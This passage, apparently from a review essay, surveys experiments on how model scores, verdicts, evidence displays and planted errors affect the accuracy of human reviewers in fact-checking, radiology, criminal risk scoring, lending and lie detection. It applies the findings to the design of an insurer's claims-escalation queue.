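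Hiding the score cut the average reviewing time from about 20 seconds per statement to 16, counting automated statements as zero. Most of the saving probably came from the narrower band. By hiding scores, an insurer could get nearly the same accuracy with a fifth less reviewing time, provided it adjusted the thresholds and told reviewers the share of valid claims in the queue.

### What changes with a better model

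Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model from 2026, with web access. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and combined its scores with the curve from their first stage. They recruited no new participants, so the results are projections that assume people would respond to a given score from Sol as they did to the same score from GPT-4o.

Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements, against 73.3% for GPT-4o. The best policy with Sol passed 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the benefit of involving people fell from 2.3 points to about 0.4. Most of the statements passed to people had scores near the edges of the band, where a person and the model are about equally accurate.

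This also limits how much showing the scores could help. A designer who hides the scores can still automate every decision, so the best policy with hidden scores is at least as accurate as Sol alone. Showing the scores can therefore raise accuracy by at most about 0.4 points across the system, or 3 points on the delegated statements. If people instead saw Sol's score on every statement and made every decision, projected accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 points below Sol alone.

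These numbers are somewhat noisy. Sol stated its probabilities in words and digits that often looked rounded, whereas the GPT-4o scores came from the model's internal probabilities for "true" and "false". The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### Amateurs who trust themselves and radiologists who distrust the model

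The fact-checkers gave the score too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points when people saw every score, while correcting their distrust of the model would add only 0.1 points.

Professional radiologists showed the opposite pattern. Agarwal and Moehring, with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, published an experiment on radiologists in 2023, and the later paper compares the two groups. The comparison uses a version of Bayes' rule that gives each source of evidence a weight. A weight of 1 is correct if the sources are independent, and a lower weight means the person underuses that source. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI 0.26, while the fact-checkers gave their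 own reading 1.6 and the AI 0.8.

Suppose a claims reviewer thinks a claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and then sees a score of 0.65. If she gave the score as much weight as the fact-checkers did, her estimate would rise to 62%, but with the radiologists' weight it would rise only to 54%. If she had started out 70% confident in the opposite answer, neither weight would change her decision. A reviewer using either weight would rarely change her decision because of a score in the escalation band, unless she had almost no view of her own.

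Showing a prediction can do harm even when average trust in it is low, since the radiology study also identified cases on which withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This hypothesis comes from two experiments with different tasks, so an insurer can't assume that its staff will behave like radiologists just because both groups are professionals.

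### Ten screens for fact-checkers

A model can pass on more than a score. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated the model's evidence from its conclusions. The task was to check single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given users. The checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among the usable runs as its confidence.

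Over all 1,918 sentences, the model was right on 87.7% and individual human raters on 75.1%. The researchers then selected the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The model was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority vote of several unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the model's output for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences.

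Next, they divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided individuals were right 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and the selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other display produced a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw only the search results reached 68.7%. Those who saw a "debate" display, with one argument for each verdict, reached 64.9%, perhaps because it had twice as much text as any other display and they ignored it.

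Showing the verdict helped raters when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and these large effects mostly cancelled out. When raters saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy on sentences the model had right rose from 71.3% to 86%. On sentences it had wrong, their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies a fall from 61.5% to about 45%. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence label also did significantly worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong, even though the label showed that confidence was low.

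With the quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong. The second increase was small enough to be chance, but the quotations did no visible harm. When a model finds a useful page but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a rater who sees only the page can draw a better one.

The theoretical limit on what a score can add doesn't apply to this kind of help. If the model finds a clause that accepts letters dated up to three days after a cancellation, that clause may settle the traveller's claim regardless of the score.

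The 6-point gain calls for caution because it was the best result from nine assisted screens, which makes its p-value of 0.023 less convincing. The researchers ran the evidence screen again with 264 participants. Combining those raters' majority votes with the model's confident decisions gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for the earlier system with unaided raters. But many of the later raters may have had practice from previous rounds, so the extra 2 points can't be attributed entirely to the screen.

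By the third round, practice had improved unaided raters from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the uncertain sentences, the evidence screen no longer gave a detectable benefit (p = 0.647), and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters worse (p = 0.004). The estimated effect would lower a rater's accuracy from 75%, for example, to about 69%.

The rule $c(a-h)$ explains this change. The model's accuracy on the uncertain sentences, $a$, stayed the same while the raters' own accuracy, $h$, rose, so they stood to lose more accuracy each time they gave up their own answer for the model's. An insurer's experienced staff are likely to resemble these practised raters more than the newcomers in the earlier round, so a pilot with new recruits could make showing a verdict look safer than it would be later.

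### Why the results differ

The break-even calculation can put several of these displays on the same scale. It also works for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares one author with the DeepMind study. The follow-up covered 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. Groups of three raters answered each question with and without help. One kind of help offered up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without confidence values. The other split the task into parts and filled in the answers the model was more confident about.

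| What people saw | Change where model was right | Change where model was wrong | Break-even accuracy | Model's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without notice (Bondi and colleagues) | +5.1 | −8.7 | 63% | 50%, or 57.7% in the full queue |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +14.7 | −16.5 | 53% | 60.5% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 | none | 60.5% |
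| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 | 69% | 65.3% |
| Partly completed task (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 | 56% | 63.4% |

The break-even figures are calculated from the reported results. The last two rows cover all questions, including those where the model was confident, and Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between conditions are observational. The rows still show how an average can hide a problem. With the partly completed tasks, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, yet raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. If the reviewer's job is to catch those mistakes, the higher average does little to make up for missing them.

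The first two rows differ largely because of what came with the model's answer. The Serengeti participants saw a label and nothing to help them judge it, while the DeepMind raters could read the reasoning and quotations behind a verdict. The raters abandoned about half of the errors they would otherwise have made when the model was right, and about a quarter of the correct answers they would otherwise have given when it was wrong. They were far from perfect at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but they did it well enough to bring the break-even below the model's actual accuracy. A calibrated score helps in another way, since a person who sees 0.52 knows that the model's answer gives almost no guidance.

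Hiding the model's verdict does not guarantee better judgment. Shi and colleagues showed raters a list of candidate answers without the model's ranking or confidence, but the raters often missed a correct alternative on the list. In one set of questions about deception, when the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters' choices from the list were correct. Plausible rationales for wrong answers may sway raters much as a recommendation would. The DeepMind quotations were copied word for word from web pages, which gave the model less opportunity to argue for its own view.

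The studies also differed in how much people's errors overlapped with the model's. When the overlap is large, reviewers can correct fewer of the model's errors. Unaided raters in the study by Shi and colleagues were right on about 76% of the questions that the model Sonnet got right, but only 37% of those it got wrong, a gap of about 39 points. The gap was 16 points for the photographs and 10 for the DeepMind sentences. In the Wikipedia experiment, once the researchers separated true statements from false ones, the correlation between people's judgments and the model's was at most 0.2.

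Low confidence also doesn't always pick out the cases where people are better than the model. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of using confidence to choose between the human's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions in each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. An insurer should therefore measure its reviewers' unaided accuracy on escalated claims before it relies on any break-even figure.

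Pay probably explains little about the results, even though the Serengeti participants earned a flat fee and the Wikipedia participants earned bonuses. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of pay directly by offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy. On the uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Accuracy with the evidence screen was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Practice changed the raters' need for help much more than the bonus did.

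## Experiments with wrong recommendations

The studies with the Serengeti photographs and the web-checked sentences used the model's own mistakes. In other experiments, researchers take cases whose answers they know, attach an invented or altered model output to each one, make some of those outputs wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong ones. They can then include as many wrong outputs as the study needs, because a good model makes too few mistakes to supply many in a short session.

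The most informative experiments also have people decide the same cases without seeing the model's output. The difference in accuracy on cases with wrong recommendations is then the harm done when the model errs. To find the model accuracy at which the benefit of showing recommendations equals the harm, an insurer would also need to know how much a correct recommendation helps. Planted-error experiments often don't measure that, and the researchers choose what share of the recommendations are wrong.

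### How far experience protects radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. The suggestions were all correct on the first ten images, which served as training, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%.

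*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes these results as falls from about 80%. But that 80% is the score on mammograms with a correct suggestion, and the experiment didn't test readers without suggestions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. For example, if they would have scored 60% unaided on both sets of mammograms, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20.

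Averaged over all 40 images, the inexperienced readers were correct about 62% of the time and the very experienced readers about 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been correct 70% of the time.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial detection tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers used the tool's real errors rather than planting any. They picked ten scans on which it had raised a false alarm, usually over a harmless loop or widening in a blood vessel. The last two columns of the table give the share of these false-alarm sites where readers were certain there was no aneurysm.

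| Readers | Mammograms: correct with a right suggestion | Mammograms: correct with a wrong suggestion | Aneurysms: ruled out without AI | Aneurysms: ruled out with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

More experienced readers deferred less in both studies, but only the aneurysm study found readers whose ratings didn't shift at all. There were only three of them, too few to establish that specialists are immune. The tasks also differed, since an aneurysm alarm marks a spot on the scan that a neuroradiologist can inspect and dismiss, while a wrong BI-RADS category gives the reader nothing specific to check.

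The aneurysm tool also helped the readers it misled. The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms when working alone and all of them with the tool. A study of only the false alarms would not have measured this gain.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which experienced readers caught fewer cancers when an AI tool had missed them. The ten readers came from the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues' summary of the same work. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking also showed slightly fewer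 and shorter fixations on these cases.

On 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or higher. On one normal mammogram, it marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on this image by themselves, but only two did so with the tool. They may have taken the score of 35 as reassurance, which a "suspicious" label alone couldn't have given them. Or they may have recalled fewer women overall in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Their recall rate on the cancers the tool did flag would help distinguish between these explanations.

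### When the model's answer stays on file

A reviewer may also agree with a model because disagreeing would look bad later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists decided from each of 90 chest X-rays whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with invented AI results of "Normal" or "Abnormal". The invented results were the same in all three AI sessions and wrong for 12 images.

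In one session, the researchers said they would keep the AI result in the patient's file, and in another they said they would delete it. In the final session, the result again stayed on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". The table gives the error rates on the 12 images with wrong AI results.

| | Cancers not followed up (4 images) | Healthy patients followed up (8 images) |
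|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong result, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Wrong result, deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong result, kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results clearly did harm in every version. Keeping them on file made the harm somewhat worse for healthy patients (p = 0.03), but the difference for missed cancers could be chance (p = 0.13). With the boxes, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images, leaving more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have contributed. The study is also tiny. One radiologist saw through the cover story and was left out of the analysis, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 readings by five readers.

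The radiologists in this experiment did not risk being sued. Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of the legal consequences. A log that stores "0.62" next to a reviewer's refusal could create the same pressure to pay at the insurer. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch recommends reducing automation bias by making users feel accountable for their decisions. This may not work if reviewers expect questions only when they overrule the model, because that gives them a reason to agree with it.

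### Altered risk scores and a disclaimer

Many US state courts use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. In one experiment, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles and was right 54.2% of the time. A second group also saw the COMPAS score and was right 51.0% of the time. A third group saw the score with a disclaimer and was right 53.5% of the time. Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference.

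The disclaimer followed wording that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had recommended. It warned that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. This warning doesn't help people decide whether a particular score is wrong. Because the participants saw genuine scores, the experiment doesn't show whether a disclaimer would protect people from an altered one.

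In a second experiment, one group saw each defendant's score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants then gave their own risk scores, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The two altered scores for a defendant were at most six points apart, so this 2.08-point difference was at least a third of the gap between them. The researchers calculated the share for each defendant and reported an average of 57%.

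Training may not protect people against wrong recommendations much better than a disclaimer does. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's normal suggestions, and the others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

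### Errors that people catch and errors they let stand

Whether reviewers catch a mistake depends at least as much on the kind of mistake as on whether they were warned about it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked values that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's definitions, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules.

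Those last errors most resemble the ones a claims reviewer would face, such as a misread policy clause. But every participant saw a suggestion, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't distinguish deference to the suggestion from errors due to the difficulty of the task. Some of the people who accepted a wrong value might have chosen it unaided.

The researchers also varied the work involved in disagreeing. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, both wrong and correct ones, so overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups. An insurer that asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the model would give its staff a similar incentive to agree.

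Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at spotting later wrong suggestions than those who saw three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect either. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI left more errors uncorrected, but this is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants took the survey that measured attitudes.

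*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested teachers on a task where the right answer was very easy to find. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise with five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8; in the lenient version, one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed grade came from a colleague and the others that it came from an algorithm.

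With the harsh grade, teachers' final marks differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points under the colleague label and 1.58 under the algorithm label. After statistical adjustment, the difference between labels was 0.30 points (p = 0.003). With the lenient grade, final marks were off by 1.93 and 1.81 points, with no detectable difference between labels. Leaving the lenient grade of 5 unchanged would have produced an error of 3 points, so teachers corrected only part of the error under either label. It is unclear how much of the remaining error came from seeing the 5, because no group graded without a proposed mark and some teachers may be generous by habit.

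Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh-grade result mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. That explanation is doubtful, since the teachers rated human graders as more capable in both versions. Teaching experience made no detectable difference. The label may matter less in other professions. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

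### When following wrong advice is reasonable

All of these researchers count it as a failure when someone follows a wrong recommendation. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that doing so can be the right response to what the person has been told. As an example, Collins cites two 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. In the first experiment's main task, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, and the AI was right 58% of the time. In the second experiment, its accuracy was about 60%.

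In the second experiment, people who worked alone were more accurate than people with AI help on the cases the AI got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring bias did harm. Collins points out that people with AI help did much better on the cases the AI got right, and that overall accuracy was about the same with and without it. Participants could have avoided any loss of accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong only by ignoring a source that the researchers had called reliable.

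The insurer's reviewer could score the maximum for automation bias without misusing any of her information. Suppose her own reading is right 70% of the time, the model's errors are unrelated to hers, and her employer says the model's recommendation is right 85% of the time. The odds that the recommendation is right are 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. If her reading contradicts it, those odds are divided by her own odds of being right (0.70/0.30, or 2.33) and fall to 2.43, which is still a 71% chance that the recommendation is right. She should therefore follow it on every claim, including those where a researcher has planted an error. If her employer had told her that the true figure was 58%, the odds would start at 1.38, below her own 2.33, and she should keep her own reading every time.

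A fair test would compare reviewers with a hypothetical reviewer who weights the advice by its stated reliability and their own evidence by its strength. If reviewers move further toward the advice than this benchmark, only the excess counts as anchoring.

The chest X-ray experiment allows a rough version of this test. The invented result was "Normal" for 4 of the 45 patients with cancer and 37 of the 45 without it, so a "Normal" result divides the odds of cancer by 9.25. A radiologist who was 90% sure of cancer would drop to 49%. She should still order the CT scan, because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The radiologists ordered scans for nearly all of these cancers when unaided, but skipped about a third when a wrong result was on file. This looks like too much deference, but the cancers may have been so faint on the images that the radiologists were barely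 persuaded to begin with. They also knew only that the system's AUC, a measure of how well it separates sick from healthy patients, was above 0.85.

Differences between groups are harder to explain in other ways when the evidence is held constant. The radiologists followed up fewer healthy patients when they expected the AI result to be deleted from the file, even though deleting it doesn't make it less reliable. The Greek teachers could work out the fair grade from the marked answers, so the label on the proposed grade should have made no difference to them.

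Collins's objection also matters in practice for the insurer. Suppose its automatic decisions are right 90% of the time and its recommendations on escalated claims are right 57.5% of the time, as they would be with scores spread evenly over the band. The model is then right on 85% of all 10,000 claims. Quoting this accurate figure in staff training would mislead reviewers about their own queue, almost exactly as Rastogi and colleagues misled their participants. The insurer can avoid this by giving reviewers the accuracy for escalated claims.

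### How the same person can trust a score too much and too little

Collins thinks that people usually give good advice too little weight, as the fact-checkers did with their calibrated scores. The COMPAS experiments show signs of both this problem and the opposite one, giving bad advice too much weight. COMPAS alone is right about 65% of the time, so participants could have raised their accuracy by about 11 points by copying its genuine predictions, but seeing the score brought them no measurable benefit. When the researchers altered the scores, participants' own ratings shifted in the same direction.

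One habit could produce both anchoring and under-response. Suppose a claims reviewer always moves her estimate 40% of the way from her own view towards the score, however good either one is. On one claim, a suspicious letter has convinced her that the claim has only a 10% chance of being valid, and then she sees a score of 0.62. By Bayes' rule she should move to 15% if her evidence is independent of the score, but she moves to 31%, which is anchoring. On another claim, she has no evidence either way, so she starts at 50%, and the score is 0.95. She should move to 95%, but she stops at 68%, which is under-response.

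The second mistake matters mostly when the model's score is confident, and the insurer's system handles those claims without her. The first can still happen in her queue, because she may have strong evidence about a claim on which the model has very little. Neither mistake changes a yes-or-no answer in these examples, since she still refuses the first claim at 31%. A person can therefore clearly anchor on a numerical scale, as in the COMPAS experiment, without making many more wrong decisions.

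### From planted errors to an escalation queue

Sánchez warns against applying the mammography figures to clinics, because the experiment planted 12 wrong suggestions in 40, far more than a system in clinical use would make. But that 30% error rate is too low for an escalation queue like the insurer's, where 42.5% of recommendations would be wrong if scores were spread evenly over the band.

The word "wrong" also means something different in these experiments. A calibrated score of 0.62 isn't wrong just because the claim turns out to be invalid. Most planted errors are flat verdicts or specific answers from a system that people have reason to think is reliable. A reviewer who knows that the model escalated a claim has good reason to trust the model less, and may follow it less often.

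The choice of cases matters too. Reversing a model's correct predictions, as Rastogi and colleagues did, tends to put errors on cases that were easy for the model and may be easy for people. A real model's errors in the band fall on difficult cases, where reviewers have fewer correct answers to lose but may give them up more readily. The chest X-ray results are some evidence of this. With the result on file, wrong results raised the error rate by 30 points on the cancers and 35 points on the healthy patients. Unaided radiologists were right on 97% of the cancers but only 49% of the healthy patients, so they gave up about 31% of their correct answers in the first group and 71% in the second. Caution probably explains part of the difference, since a radiologist who wrongly agrees with "Abnormal" risks only an extra scan.

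The share of answers that people give up is more useful to the insurer than the drop in accuracy, because it is the $c$ in the rule $c(a-h)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ the reviewer's. The invented chest X-ray results were right on 87% of all images. If a reviewer who is right 70% of the time received equally accurate advice and switched in 31% of disagreements, her accuracy would rise by about 5 points. The insurer's recommendations are right 57.5% of the time, so switching at the same rate would lower her accuracy by about 4 points, and switching in 71% of disagreements would lower it by 9.

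These losses are based on the assumption that she switches as often when the model is right as when it is wrong. The switching rates come from five radiologists who believed they had a good system. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, which is close to the lower of the two rates. Neither group was reviewing cases that the model had declined to decide.

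## Experiments on how confidence is displayed

Most of the planted errors were verdicts with no indication of confidence, so the people who followed them usually didn't know how sure the model was. An exact score, a coarse level or a phrase such as "probably valid" would have shown this. Such a display may lead reviewers to follow the model more often when its stated confidence is high. It may also help them decide more cases correctly, but the two effects are easy to confuse, and the first can occur without the second.

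### Confidence that changed choices but not accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested for both effects. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Each worker made 40 predictions, spread evenly over five levels of model confidence from 50% to 100%. After answering, half of the workers saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether workers saw the model's prediction. Those who didn't had to choose between their own answer and the model's without knowing what the model had predicted.

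Workers who saw the confidence figure switched to the model more often when the figure was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the figure made little difference, though below 60% workers seemed slightly less willing to switch. The pattern was the same whether or not they saw the prediction. Without the figure, workers switched about equally often at every confidence level. The figure therefore helped workers follow the model selectively, but it did not detectably improve their accuracy.

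Zhang and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from showing workers the model's confidence, and suggest that this was because people and the model struggled with the same cases. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Workers were more likely to keep their own answers when the model's confidence was low, but those answers were weak, and more likely to agree with the model when its confidence was high, but they mostly agreed with it on those cases already. With only 36 workers in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points.

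The insurer escalates claims when the model's confidence is between 50% and 65%, the range in which showing the figure had the least effect. If the scores were rounded to tenths, nearly every claim in the queue would show 5 or 6 out of 10.

Showing confidence without a prediction avoids pulling a reviewer towards "pay" or "refuse", but the workers used the confidence level to decide whether to hand the case to the model. In an escalation queue, that would return the claim to the system that had just escalated it.

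In a small follow-up with nine workers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with bars showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction. On doubtful cases the bars could look mixed, which might have made people more careful. The workers still switched about equally often at every level of model confidence.

### Loan specialists with a score, a cut-off or nothing

A less detailed display improved decisions in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with 149 US loan specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average. The specialists decided whether to approve real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Each judged ten loans under each of five conditions: with no AI signal, with the model's score for the chance of repayment, and with a message saying whether that score was above or below 30, 50 or 70 (one condition for each cut-off).

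| Signal | Correct, all loans | Correct, loans scored 34 to 66 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| Exact score | 69.8% | 57.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% | 66.3% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% | – |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% | – |

The cut-off at 50 beat the exact score by 4 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7. The advantage was 2.9 points after Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for which loans each specialist saw under each condition. Among specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage was only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The cut-offs at 30 and 70 brought no clear benefit over working alone, so the gain depended on where the cut-off was and not just on the simpler message.

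The specialists gave their own reading too much weight, often letting it overrule the model's score even though it added no information beyond that score in this experiment. A message of "above 50" is more persuasive than a bare 51 because it could also mean 95. The gain from showing the cut-off instead of the exact score was concentrated among specialists who, on a separate test, tended to neglect a machine's advice. They did 4.4 points better with the cut-off, while the others did slightly better with the exact score, though that difference could be due to chance.

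The table's last column most resembles an escalation queue. The cut-off beat the exact score by a larger margin there, 8.4 points, and specialists who saw the exact score did 3 points worse than those who saw nothing. A simple test suggests chance could easily explain the 3-point gap but probably not the 8.4-point one. However, the published regressions imply that everyone judged the same 50 loans, of which only about 18 scored between 34 and 66. The results for this range could be quite different with another 18 loans.

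These loans may also have favoured the coarse signal. The model's recommendations were right 82% of the time overall. If that figure applies to these 50 loans, the published breakdown implies that the recommendations were right on roughly 70% to 75% of those in the middle range. If the scores in that range, 34 to 66, were calibrated, the recommendations would be right at most 66% of the time. The exact numbers seem to have understated the model's accuracy, so a specialist who read a 55 literally would have trusted the model too little.

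The model's accuracy $a$ was about 0.73 and the unaided specialists' accuracy $h$ was 0.61, so by the rule $c(a-h)$, following the recommendation more often helped. But the insurer's reviewer is more accurate than the recommendations in her queue, so a more persuasive message would lower her accuracy.

Specialists spent 42.6 seconds on each loan with the cut-off at 50, about 7% less than with the exact score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let them choose a display, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a cut-off and 35 chose no AI. Half of those who had done best with a cut-off chose the exact score, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display they perform best with.

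Specialists' past decisions may be a better guide. Dreyfuss and Hoong used them to predict how each specialist would perform with different cut-offs, and estimated that personal cut-offs would add another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test this kind of adaptation. An insurer could try the same with its own records, but it would need enough claims per reviewer to tell a real difference from luck.

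### Why three levels made no difference to fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues found no such advantage for their Stoplight display in the fact-checking experiment. People who saw one of the three labels were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 72.3% for those who saw exact scores. With 16,000 judgments under each policy, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The two results are compatible because the displays could help or harm decisions in different ways. The loan specialists' own readings added no information to the score, so the best decision was always to approve above 50 and refuse below it. The message gave them everything they needed to do this, so hiding the exact number removed nothing useful. The message also corrected a strong tendency to neglect the model.

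The fact-checkers could search the web, so they had information the model lacked. Someone who has found weak evidence against a statement should still accept it at a score of 0.9 but perhaps not at 0.7, and the label "Likely True" covered both scores. The fact-checkers also underweighted the model's score only slightly, so there was less distrust for a coarser display to correct.

It also matters whether a display has a middle label. Stoplight labelled scores from 0.40 to 0.68 "Uncertain" and recommended neither answer, while the loan specialists received a direction on every application, including the doubtful ones where they gained the most. The traveller's claim, at 0.62, would be labelled "Uncertain" on the fact-checkers' scale and "above 50" in the loan specialists' message. Both displays are coarse, but only the second pushes the reviewer towards paying.

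### Confident accusations

People's response to an AI verdict can depend as much on what the verdict is as on how confident it is. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether ten short statements about events such as an operation or a car accident were true. Half were lies. Participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), then marked their own judgment on the same scale. The AI was right 54% or 89% of the time, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 373 people.

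The more confident the model was, the further people's marks were from the model's. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to accept highly confident predictions, but part of it follows from how they measured it. A participant who always places her mark halfway between the midpoint and the model's mark will be 2 points from the model when its mark is 4 points from the midpoint, and 22 points from it when its mark is 44 points from the midpoint. She has given the model the same weight both times, so the greater distance doesn't show that its confidence put her off.

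The difference between the two verdicts is harder to explain that way. People's marks were on average 19 points closer to the "true" end than the model's when its verdict was "lie", but only 5 points closer to the "lie" end when its verdict was "true". The size of the gap, regardless of direction, grew with confidence for "lie" verdicts but not for "true" ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences.

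An insurer's reviewers might likewise resist a score of 0.38 more than a score of 0.62, though both are equally far from 0.5. Staff who handle suspicious claims every day may be less reluctant than the volunteers were.

Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a true statement gets a higher mark than a lie. People using the better model reached 0.76, while the model alone reached 0.90. People using the weaker model reached 0.57 and that model alone reached 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people judged more accurately with the verdicts than they would have alone.

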